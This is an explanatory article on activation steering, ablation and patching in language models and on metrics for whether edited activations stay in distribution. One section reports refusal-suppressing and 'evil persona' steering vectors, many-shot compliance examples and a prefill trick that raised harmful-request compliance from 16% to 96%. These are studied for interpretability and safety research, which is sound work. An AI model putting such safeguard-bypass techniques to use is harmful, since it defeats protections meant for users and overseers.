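# Measuring whether activation interventions keep a language model in distribution

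## What activation interventions do and what in distribution can mean

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a few dozen layers, each of which produces one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation intervention, or edit, replaces an activation with another vector during the run, and the remaining layers compute from the new vector. Some researchers do this to change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for instance to make it flatter its users less. Others do it to test an explanation. For example, if some direction in the activations encodes grammatical number, then changing an activation along that direction should turn "is" into "are".

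Training fitted the later layers to vectors that text produces, but in both uses an edited vector may be one that text never produces. The model's behavior after the edit may then be poor evidence of how it ordinarily works, or the edit may cause damage along with the wanted change. Researchers therefore ask whether an edit keeps the model "in distribution", a phrase they use in at least five different senses.

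### The residual stream and the common edits

Most edits act on the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) adds its output. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

h̃ = h + Attn(h at this and all earlier positions)

h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

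Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, an edit at one layer carries into later layers, and attention also carries it to later positions.

The simplest edit adds a fixed steering vector v, multiplied by a steering strength α:

h′ = h + αv

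In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) call this constant steering and classify many of the best-known methods as forms of it. The vector v is usually the average activation over prompts that show the behaviour minus the average over prompts that do not (a difference in means). Directional ablation, a closely related method, removes the activation's component along v. If v has length one, the result is h′ = h − (h·v)v.

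Ablation in the wider sense disables a whole component, such as a neuron or an attention head. If a(x) is the component's value on input x, the researcher puts in a value that carries no information about x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common choices:

- zero ablation: a′ = 0
- mean ablation: a′ = the average of a over a dataset
- resample ablation: a′ = a(x*), where x* is another input drawn at random

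Besides zero, mean and resample ablation, a fourth kind replaces an activation with the constant that damages the model's predictions least. The choice of replacement matters because zero is an arbitrary value. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), zero ablation can take a model far out of distribution, while mean and resample ablation keep it closer to its usual activations.

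Activation patching borrows a vector from another run. With h_t from the target prompt and h_s from a source prompt, a full patch is

h′ = h_s

A partial patch copies only some coordinates or directions from another activation and keeps the rest of h_t. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can be unnatural even when both activations are natural. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper's proof extends to every shape except a box lined up with the axes.

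### Sparse autoencoders and clamping

One further edit depends on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of latents, most of them zero:

f(h) = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, in which each latent f_i has its own decoder direction d_i:

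ĥ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

Standard training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_i|, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that pushes latents towards zero. As a result, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread (the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability researchers), a very small fraction of a large pool of latents accounts for any given token. The number of latents active on one activation is called L0.

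Many latents respond to a recognisable concept, which makes them attractive handles. Clamping latent i to a chosen value c gives

h′ = h + (c − f_i(h)) d_i

This steers h along d_i with a strength that depends on h. It preserves the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas passing on the reconstruction ĥ makes the reconstruction error part of the edit. The value of c can be large, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply feature values by up to fifteen.

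### Five meanings of "in distribution"

For any of these edits, a claim that the model stays in distribution may mean that the edited activation is:

1. *Reachable*: some prompt makes the unedited model produce exactly this vector.
2. *Typical*: the vector lies in a region where natural activations are dense, whether or not any prompt hits it exactly. *MANCE* (2026) models that region as a lower-dimensional surface, a manifold, and calls an edit constrained when the edited point remains on it.
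3. *Right for the context*: the vector agrees with everything else the model has computed from this particular prompt. Li and Janson use the word "spoofing" for edits that insert false information about the input, and they warn that a clash with the information left in place can make later activations incoherent.
4. *Followed by ordinary computation*: the later layers handle the vector by the routes they use on natural inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, count an edit as failing when its result depends on downstream computation absent from natural runs with the same output.
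5. *Followed by ordinary output*: the predictions or the generated text look like something the unedited model would produce. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses the phrase "off the data manifold" in this sense, about next-token predictions and not about activations.

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) shows how much these can differ. Its prompts contain a short story and a question about it. One prompt asks which city its story is set in. Another has a story about Bob in Paris but asks a different question. Variengien and Winsor patch the mid-layer residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second. The model then answers "Paris", answering the first prompt's question from the second prompt's story. In 98 of 106 pairings of model and task, the edited model kept more than 70% of the original probability of the correct answer.

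That edit is in distribution in some senses and not in others. A real prompt produced the vector, so it is reachable and as typical as any other natural activation. But it is wrong for its context, because it encodes a question that is not in the Bob prompt. The later layers seem to look up an answer as they normally would, as Variengien and Winsor conclude, so the computation is arguably ordinary. The output is a sensible word but a wrong answer to the question in the text.

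The opposite disagreement also occurs. Liu and Chen planted dormant pathways in four language models. On one task, the edits that succeeded through those pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the other successful edits.

### Can any prompt reach a steered activation?

Reachability, the strictest of the five meanings, requires that some prompt would produce the steered activation. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no such prompt exists.

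A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so it has finitely many possible prompts. Even without a length limit, the prompts would be countable, because they could be written in a single endless list. Each prompt produces one vector per layer and position, so the natural activations are countable too. They lie in a continuous space, where a countable set of points has no volume. If a randomly drawn vector is added to a natural activation, the probability that the result is another natural activation is therefore zero.

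Real steering vectors, however, come from the same model's activations rather than from random draws, so a systematic coincidence is conceivable. To rule it out, Mishra and colleagues extend a proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that distinct prompts almost surely give distinct activations. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting values of the model's parameters.

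The proof uses real-analytic functions, those that equal their own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. A transformer with the usual smooth components is real-analytic in its parameters Θ. A difference-in-means vector is a sum of activations minus another sum, so it is real-analytic too. Write F(s′; Θ) for the natural activation on a candidate prompt and F̃(s; Θ) for the activation in the steered run just before v is added. The squared mismatch is then also real-analytic:

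g(Θ) = ‖F(s′; Θ) − F̃(s; Θ) − v(Θ)‖²

One setting of the parameters where g is above zero is enough to show that an exact match has probability zero, even if that setting makes a useless language model.

Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. When comparing position i of the steered prompt with a different position k of the candidate, they set everything in the model to zero except the vectors that mark these positions, so the model outputs only a position marker. The steering vector then depends only on the lengths of the prompts used to extract it. A match would require every positive example to be exactly k tokens long and every negative example exactly i tokens long, which is not the case in practical datasets. When the positions are the same, Mishra and colleagues separate the prompts by giving different tokens perpendicular embeddings, or by pointing an attention head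 at the first token where the prompts differ. The result still holds after gradient descent because, by Nikolaou and colleagues' argument, ordinary training never concentrates the distribution of possible parameters on a set with zero volume.

The theorem requires at least two prompts on each side of the contrast because, with only one on each side, adding the difference to the negative prompt's activation gives exactly the positive prompt's activation. A deliberately chosen vector can force such a match, but a further theorem shows that the steered and natural runs almost surely diverge again at the next token.

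#### The search for a matching prompt

The experiments used three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that induces an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each vector. The main tool was SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations. SIPIT tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. Nikolaou and colleagues used it to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small's natural activations without an error.

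SIPIT failed at the first token on steered activations, for every model and every prompt. Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match. This usually recovered the original prompt word for word, even at high steering strengths, and the model gave its normal, unsteered reply to the recovered prompt. So the steered activations matched no prompt, but they were usually closest to the original prompt rather than to another one that would naturally produce the steered behaviour.

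SIPIT only considers prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put between 1 and 64 worked examples of compliance with harmful requests before the test question, a known way to weaken refusals. The Llama model began to comply with 32 or more examples, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added, and the closest match came from the prompt with no examples. On the other models, the distance stayed roughly flat or rose slightly. This suggests that steering and added examples produce compliance through different internal processes. However, the baseline was the bare prompt rather than a harmless prefix of equal length, so some of the increase in distance may come from the thousands of extra tokens of context. Stronger evidence came from asking the Llama model to copy out the steered reply. It did so verbatim, but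 its activations at those positions still did not match the steered ones.

That last case also shows a limit of the theorem, which covers internal states but not behaviour. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, forcing replies to begin with the word "Here" raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 16% to 96%, compared with 98% for steering. On a model with special adversarial training, the same trick never worked, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. Their advice to measure steering and text-based attacks separately seems right to me, because success with steering is no evidence either way about whether a user with only a text box could get the same result.

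#### Why exact reachability cannot rank methods

The argument applies to small edits too. Even if the steering strength is cut to a billionth, the edited activation is almost surely one that no prompt produces. In the position-marker construction above, a strength below one makes a match harder. An edit too slight to change a single word therefore fails the test, just as an edit that makes the model incoherent does. A full patch from another prompt passes, including the one that made a model answer a question it had not been asked. It would pass even if the source prompt were gibberish, since the theorem counts every string of tokens as a prompt.

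A useful measure has to capture how far an edit moves the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues give one threshold. Their algorithm, SIPIT, still recovers the original prompt if the edit is shorter than half the smallest distance between the activations of candidate tokens at that position. Mishra and colleagues leave open the broader question of how close steered activations come to natural ones.

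Another approach is to compare the edit with what a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte run the same reply with and without a steering instruction in the prompt and subtract the activations, which turns prompting itself into an activation edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas constant steering pushes equally at every token. This substantive difference suggests varying the steering strength by token. Zhu and Zhu find that an edit can partly match a prompt. If the surrounding activations are held fixed, then under mild conditions some edit to an existing token gives one attention head exactly the output that an added prompt token would have given. This does not contradict the theorem, because the match covers only that head's output and not the state of the whole model, but it does show that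 a vector no prompt can produce may still have an effect that a prompt can produce.

#### What finite precision changes

The proofs assume real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round. A small enough edit therefore has no effect, because the sum rounds back to the natural activation. Rounding also invalidates the counting argument. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow 2^65,536 different vectors. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 17 bits per token, so prompts of around 3,900 tokens outnumber the vectors, and some prompts must share an activation. This removes the general reason for thinking that no prompt can produce a steered activation, but it does not show that such a prompt exists.

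In practice, collisions are hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts. They also found none after rounding the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding the activations themselves is harsher, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Mishra and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover such rounding, though their experiments gave the same result on a 4-bit Llama model. So there is good reason to expect unreachability in the models people use, but no proof.

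### What researchers want to claim

Papers on steering and interpretability tend to make one of three claims, and each calls for a different meaning of "in distribution".

A claim that an edit is natural usually means that the edited activation is typical. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how Gemma 3 comes to state its confidence in words, reports that its interventions remain within the natural activation distribution. The evidence is the angle between the edited and original activations and the ratio of their lengths, both compared with the ordinary variation between activations at the same positions. This is a reasonable check for gross disruption, but it does not test whether the edited activation suits its context.

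The claim that an edit has no side effects is about the model's behaviour, and it requires a list of behaviours that should stay the same. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measures side effects for edits that swap one concept for another. It takes questions the model answers correctly about a third concept, from the same relation and the same level of the concept hierarchy, and reports the share the model gets wrong after the edit. On Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's own method scored 0.56 for the intended effect and 0.21 for side effects, while a simpler averaging method scored 0.16 and 0.06. The averaging method had fewer side effects but also much less of the intended effect, so side-effect figures mean little unless the methods compared have equal effect. *MANCE* includes this condition in its Manifold Constraint Hypothesis, which states that among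 edits with a matched effect on the target concept, those that stay on the manifold preserve other concepts better. This link between typicality and side effects is a hypothesis to test, so a paper that shows only that edited activations are typical has not shown that the edit is free of side effects.

The most demanding claim, and the one interpretability research depends on, is that an edit is faithful to the model's own mechanism. It requires the model to compute as it ordinarily does downstream of the edit, which neither a typical vector nor a correct answer guarantees. Grant and colleagues add that the same departure from the natural distribution can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another.

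Someone who only wants a politer chatbot may not need to measure whether its activations stay in distribution. On a common practical view, steering that goes off-manifold can still be useful if it changes the behaviour as intended and the side effects are acceptable. This seems right, but it means testing the outputs instead of the activations, and checking for side effects across everything else the model is supposed to do.

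## Distance from natural activations

The most direct way to test whether an edited activation is typical is to measure its distance from natural ones. This requires a reference set of activations sampled from the unedited model at the same layer. Natural activations also lie some distance from one another, so the edited activation's distance means little without a baseline, which is the distance measured in the same way for a natural activation that is not in the reference set.

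### Scores for a single activation

The simplest score is the activation's length, or norm. For an activation with d numbers,

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

The researcher records the norms in the reference set and checks whether the edited activation's norm falls within their range. The comparison has to stay within one layer because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in standard transformers (*The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, 2026).

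A norm check can catch strong steering. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, observe that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to work. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length makes the activation 41% longer. But a norm check can't catch an activation of ordinary length that points in a direction text never produces.

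The Mahalanobis distance takes direction into account. The researcher computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the reference set, and scores an activation a as

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Mahalanobis distance divides each shift from the mean by the natural spread in that direction. Suppose natural activations form a two-dimensional cloud with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other. A shift of 5 from the mean along the wide axis gives a distance of 5/10 = 0.5, which is common among natural activations. The same shift along the narrow axis gives 5/1 = 5, which is further out than almost any natural activation.

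The distance that counts as suspicious depends on the number of dimensions, d. Over the reference set, D² averages d whatever the shape of the data, so an activation of 4,096 numbers typically has a distance of about 64. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, by default flags patched activations whose distance exceeds 2. This cutoff is sensible in one dimension, but it would flag nearly every unedited activation on a full residual-stream vector. A cutoff set at a percentile of the natural distances is safer. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the 95th percentile to limit steering strength, which by construction rejects one in twenty reference activations.

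Because D² sums over thousands of dimensions, it can also miss an edit that is extreme in only one of them. If natural activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in 4,096 dimensions, D² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. Pushing an activation five standard deviations along one direction adds only about 25. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) simulates a similar failure, in which dimensions that carry no useful signal outweigh the few that separate ordinary inputs from unusual ones, and corrects it by subtracting the distance to a broad background Gaussian. With an edit, the researcher knows which direction changed, so a simpler remedy is to also report the number of standard deviations along that direction.

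Vogels and colleagues avoid the high-dimensional problem by first applying principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. However, anyone checking edits this way will miss shifts along the directions PCA drops. In the two-dimensional example, PCA would keep the wide axis and drop the narrow one, so a shift of 5 along the narrow axis would score zero.

The Mahalanobis distance can also mislead because it treats natural activations as a single cloud. Suppose they form two tight clusters of equal size, at −10 and +10. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is about 10, so natural activations score about 1. The midpoint scores 0, which is better than any natural activation, even though the nearest one is about 10 away. Mean ablation always scores 0 against the dataset that supplied the mean, however far that mean is from any natural activation.

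*Rainproof* (2022), a study of how to detect unusual inputs to text generators, calls the assumption that activations form a single cloud the measure's main drawback. In text classification, fitting one Gaussian per class reduces the problem, but text generators have no such classes, even though their features form several clusters. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) gives some evidence that natural activations in language models sit in distinct basins of attraction, and hypothesizes that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back into one of them. If so, an edit could move an activation from one basin to another while hardly changing its distance from the overall mean.

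Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume any particular shape:

d_k(a) = ‖a − x₍k₎‖

Here x₍k₎ is the k-th closest activation in the reference set. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses the k-th neighbour rather than the first so that the score depends less on any individual sample. It calibrates the score by measuring each reference activation's distance to its neighbours among the others. In the two-cluster example, the midpoint scores about 10, while natural activations score close to 0. According to *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023), researchers proposed nearest-neighbour distance in place of Mahalanobis distance for spotting unusual inputs because nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution.

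Neighbour distance can also be misleading in high dimensions. If activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, they lie about 64 from their mean but about 90 from one another. The mean then passes the test easily, because it is closer to every natural activation than they are to each other. The effect is weaker for real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Still, an unusually small neighbour distance, like a large one, is a sign that an activation is unnatural.

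The local-PCA residual measures the distance to a surface instead of to individual points. For each reference activation x_i, the researcher finds its nearest neighbours, applies PCA to them, and keeps enough directions to explain most of the local variance (95% in Grant and colleagues' version). With those directions as the columns of a matrix U_i, the score is

D_PCA(a) = minᵢ ‖(I − U_i U_iᵀ)(a − x_i)‖

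The matrix I − U_i U_iᵀ removes the part of the displacement that runs along the local surface and leaves the part perpendicular to it. Changes in the directions in which nearby natural activations vary therefore don't add to the score, however large they are, so a point can be far from the data along one of these directions and still score zero.

Grant and colleagues also use two related scores. Local linear reconstruction finds the weights w_j, summing to one, that best rebuild the activation from its neighbours, and reports the leftover ‖a − Σ w_j x_j‖. The weights may be negative, so it too can give a low score to a point well outside its neighbourhood. Kernel density estimation places a Gaussian bump of width b on each of the n reference activations and averages their heights:

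p(a) = (1/(n b^d)) Σ exp(−‖a − x_i‖² / 2b²)

The score is −log p(a), up to a constant, and depends on the choice of b. Vogels and colleagues point out that estimating a density well in thousands of dimensions takes an impractical number of samples.

### Distances between whole samples

The scores above apply to one activation at a time. The Fréchet distance and the earth mover's distance compare a sample of edited activations with a sample of natural ones, so they cannot score a single edit.

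For the Fréchet distance, the researcher fits a Gaussian to each sample and compares the means and covariances:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Luo and colleagues applied it to samples of 50,000 activations, taking one token per document. As a baseline they compared natural activations with other natural activations, which gave 0.22 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.60 for an 8-billion-parameter one. SAE reconstructions scored 1.99 and 6.91, or about 9 and 2.7 times the baseline. With baselines this far apart, the raw distances cannot be compared between models. The measure also inherits the single-cloud problem: two tight clusters and one broad Gaussian with the same mean and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero.

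The earth mover's distance does tell those two apart. It is the least average distance that one sample has to move to become the other. For N natural activations h_i and N edited ones ĥ_i, it equals

EMD = min_π (1/N) Σ ‖h_i − ĥ_π(i)‖

where π ranges over all ways of pairing the two samples one to one. Finding the best pairing exactly is expensive, so researchers usually approximate it.

The Fréchet distance and the earth mover's distance reveal little about constant steering when they compare steered activations with the unsteered originals. Adding αv to every activation moves the mean by αv and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the Fréchet distance is exactly ‖αv‖². The earth mover's distance is exactly ‖αv‖, because no pairing can bring the average movement below the shift in the mean. Both distances depend only on the length of the edit, so a shift in a direction where activations vary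 little scores the same as an equally long shift in a direction where they vary a lot. It is more informative to compare steered activations with natural ones that already have the property the edit is meant to produce.

### How far common edits move activations

Grant and colleagues studied this question with a proof and measurements. The proof concerns partial patches, which swap coordinates between natural activations. Its general form shows why the problem can also occur with shapes other than a disc.

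If swapping coordinate values between points in a region of natural activations never produces a point outside it, the region must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. We can build any such combination by starting with an activation that has the first value, copying in the second value from an activation that has it, then the third, and so on. Every step stays inside the region, so the finished vector is inside it too. The only convex regions (those without dents or gaps) with this property are boxes aligned with the axes. For any other convex shape, trying enough swaps will eventually produce a vector outside it.

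Correlation between coordinates is enough to cause this in practice. If the cloud from the earlier example is rotated by 45 degrees, so that its wide axis runs along the diagonal, the points (7, 7) and (−7, −7) are both ordinary, with Mahalanobis distances of about 1. Swapping their second coordinates gives (7, −7), which lies across the narrow axis at a distance of about 10. The theorem does not cover how often swaps move activations out of distribution, or how far.

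The measurements covered three kinds of edit:

- Mean-difference patching on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a task where the edit changes which entity the model links to which attribute. The sample was 100 contexts with four token positions each, and the reported distance is an average over all layers.
- SAE reconstruction at layer 25 of the same model, with 2,000 vectors.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS), with 1,000 vectors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. DAS learns a change of coordinates in which a few coordinates carry one variable of a hypothesised algorithm, and then swaps those coordinates between prompts.

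In each case, Grant and colleagues computed the earth mover's distance between the original activations and the edited ones. For the baseline, they computed the same distance after replacing each edited activation with the natural activation it was meant to imitate. This baseline is demanding because it includes the movement that a perfect edit would cause. All three kinds of edit produced distances above it, including edits that changed the model's behaviour as intended with high accuracy.

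Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that divergence is common, but they do not conclude that the methods are invalid. For mean-difference patching, they found the lowest earth mover's distance at layer 10, but the ranking of layers by this distance did not always match how divergent the activations looked in two-dimensional plots. These plots leave out most of the variation, so it is unclear which better reflects divergence.

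A separate experiment suggests that the distance can predict how well an alignment transfers to new classes. Grant and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic vectors in which two features determined the class, learned DAS alignments on some classes, and tested them on others. Across 30 alignments, those with a larger earth mover's distance in training were less accurate on the held-out classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. However, the alignments came from three training objectives, two of which penalised divergence directly, so differences between the objectives may explain some of the relationship.

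### Natural activations in the wrong context

If the source prompt of a full patch is in the reference set, the nearest-neighbour distance is zero. Variengien and Winsor's patched model, which answered "Paris" to a question that was not in its prompt, would pass any of these tests as long as the reference set covered both prompts. Distances between samples can also miss activations that don't match their prompts. Shuffling activations among prompts at random gives prompts the wrong activations but leaves the sample unchanged, so both the Fréchet distance and the earth mover's distance are zero.

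Joining the activations at every position in a layer gives one long vector, and patching one position swaps some of that vector's coordinates. The resulting vector can be far from any that occurs naturally, even when each of its parts is natural.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compares rival hypotheses about how a model's components interact. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean-square difference between the hypotheses was more than ten times as large on joint states as on states recorded at single sites. Experiments on one component at a time may therefore fail to distinguish hypotheses that differ greatly on joint states.

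A researcher can compute a distance on the joined vector instead. This is difficult because each extra position adds thousands of dimensions, while the number of natural examples stays the same.

### The choice of reference set

Whether an edited activation counts as in distribution also depends on which natural activations the researcher collects. For an edit that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, the reference set might contain activations on general web text, on harmless requests that the model answers, or on harmful requests that it happens to answer. The edited activation could be typical relative to one of these sets and extreme relative to another.

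Papers differ widely in which activations they use as a reference. Luo and colleagues sample from a large web corpus and leave out the special token that begins each sequence. Vogels and colleagues use only the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, then apply the resulting limit at every token position they steer. An activation that passes their test resembles those at the end of prompts that elicit the behaviour, but it need not resemble activations from the middle of a sentence and may be rare in text generally.

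Even a few reference activations that are far larger than the rest can inflate the covariance and shrink the Mahalanobis distance of every edit along those activations' directions.

The best set of natural activations to compare against depends on the claim being tested. Activations from a broad corpus suit the claim that an activation is typical of the model in general. The claim that it is right for its context requires activations from closely matched prompts, taken at the same position and with the same relevant facts. Few examples usually match this closely.

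### Too few natural activations

With few examples, almost any edit will seem to leave the natural region, because a sample of n activations varies in at most n − 1 independent directions, while the space has thousands. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a theorem about edits that leave the observed directions and illustrates the small-sample problem.

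Their theorem concerns what a researcher can learn by observing natural activations and outputs alone. Let F(H) be the model's output for activation H, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Let Δ(H) be the edit, with average ū. The quantity of interest is the edit's first-order effect, meaning its effect if the output changed in a straight line:

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

where ∇F is the gradient, the slope of the output in each direction. Let V be the set of directions spanned by differences between natural activations. If ū has any component outside V, Guo and colleagues prove that observations alone are compatible with every possible value of α, positive or negative.

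The proof builds a second function that fits the same data. Choose a natural activation x₁ and a vector ζ perpendicular to V, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

For any natural x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F and F_ζ agree. But the edit's effect is larger under F_ζ by ūᵀζ, and rescaling ζ can make this gap in effect any number. The argument assumes that adding a linear term to F gives another admissible function. Stronger knowledge of the later layers could rule out some of these functions, but a limit on how sharply the gradient changes would not help.

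This limit applies to correlational evidence, and a researcher who has the model can avoid it by computing the gradient directly. Guo and colleagues tested this by ablating single SAE latents in four models. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes fitted to natural activations.

Guo and colleagues tested whether real edits leave V by grouping their test prompts into strata by task, answer and length in tokens. No stratum had more than eleven prompts, so the observed activations in each spanned at most ten dimensions. The median share of a steering edit's length outside that span was 99.94% to 99.97%, depending on the model.

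Those figures mostly reflect the size of the strata. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction has about 99.9% of its length outside any given ten-dimensional subspace. Natural activations fail the same test, since in all but one of the assessed strata for each model they were affinely independent, meaning that none lay in the affine span of the others. Guo and colleagues note that a small observed span does not imply that the full population of natural activations is low-dimensional. Their figures show that the theorem applies to the prompts they observed, but are not evidence that steering is unnatural.

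The same shortage undermines the Mahalanobis distance. With no more samples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so the researcher needs a workaround. One option is to ignore the directions in which the sample does not vary, which gives any displacement along them a score of zero. Another is to add a small constant λ to the variance in every direction, so that a displacement of length L along those same directions contributes about L/√λ. The same edit can look perfectly natural or extreme depending on this choice. The obvious safeguard is to score held-out natural activations in the same way.

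Mishra and colleagues' search for a matching prompt partly avoids the trade-off between context and sample size. It tries every token in the vocabulary after the same prefix, which yields more than 100,000 reference activations that share a context. Steered activations lay far from all of them. However, most of these reference activations come from tokens that no writer would put in that place, and the set excludes every activation that would require different earlier text.

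## Sparse autoencoder scores for an edited activation

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct natural activations at one layer, using only a few latents for each. An activation unlike those in training should therefore need more latents, have a larger reconstruction error, or both. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *At the Edge of Understanding* to detect unusual prompts, and a researcher can test an edited activation the same way.

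### Computing the scores

For an edited activation h′, the test has five steps:

1. Encode h′ to get its latents f(h′).
2. Count the latents above zero: L0(h′) = Σ 1[f_i(h′) > 0], where 1[…] is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise.
3. Decode them to get the reconstruction ĥ′.
4. Divide the squared error by the squared distance from the mean natural activation μ: r(h′) = ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² / ‖h′ − μ‖².
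5. Compute both numbers for natural activations from the same layer and token positions, and check where those of h′ fall in the spread.

Papers usually report an average over many activations, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean of the training activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time.

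Natural activations often score far from zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, on unedited prompts. The unexplained fraction ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B to 0.53 at layer 22, so a score of 0.3 would be high at layer 0 and low at layer 22. The kind of text probably matters too. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained for a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that predicted much of the error from the activation itself, so error also varies systematically from token to token. Scoring the same token before and after the edit helps control for this.

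Natural activations can have large reconstruction errors, so an unusually small error also suggests that an activation is out of distribution. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which is about half the variance at layer 22. If encoding the reconstruction gives the same latents, the error is exactly zero. A test that flags only high errors would rank this edit above every natural activation, so the test should flag unusually low errors too.

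### Evidence from unusual text

Suresh and colleagues combine the two ideas in one number, which they call an energy score:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ f_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and p_i is the share of training examples on which latent i fires. The second term replaces the plain count with a weighted sum, where strong activations of rare latents contribute the most.

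In one experiment, a small character-level GPT-2 model was trained on simple stories without typos and then given stories with typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more distinct latents fired at layer 6 than on clean text. With typos in half the words, the mean energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7, or about 8%. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training data. The energy score can therefore detect a shift across many texts even when it cannot classify each one.

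On the texts where a fifth of the words had typos, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance had an absolute correlation below 0.09. The two evidently measure different things, so an activation passing one test is weak evidence that it would pass the other.

These experiments tested unusual inputs but no edited activations. Every activation came from a model reading a real prompt, so a high score can show that an activation is rare, but not that text never produces it.

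### Edits that the latent count misses

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents, so L0 is k for almost any input. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) equates the two. Because L0 hardly varies in TopK autoencoders, Suresh and colleagues restrict their method to SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

The set of latents that fire can be informative even when their number is fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares an image's latents with the average latents for the class an image classifier predicts, and flags the image if the cosine similarity is too low. A language model has no such classes, but one could average the latents over closely matched prompts instead.

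In ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders the count can vary, but an edit may stay below the thresholds. A JumpReLU latent passes on its input if it exceeds a learned threshold θ and otherwise outputs zero. Write the edit as h′ = h + δ. It changes the input to latent i by w_i·δ, where w_i is that latent's row of the encoder matrix. If the active latents' inputs do not change and the inactive ones stay below their thresholds, then the latents and the reconstruction are the same as before. The whole edit ends up in the error:

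h′ − ĥ′ = (h − ĥ) + δ

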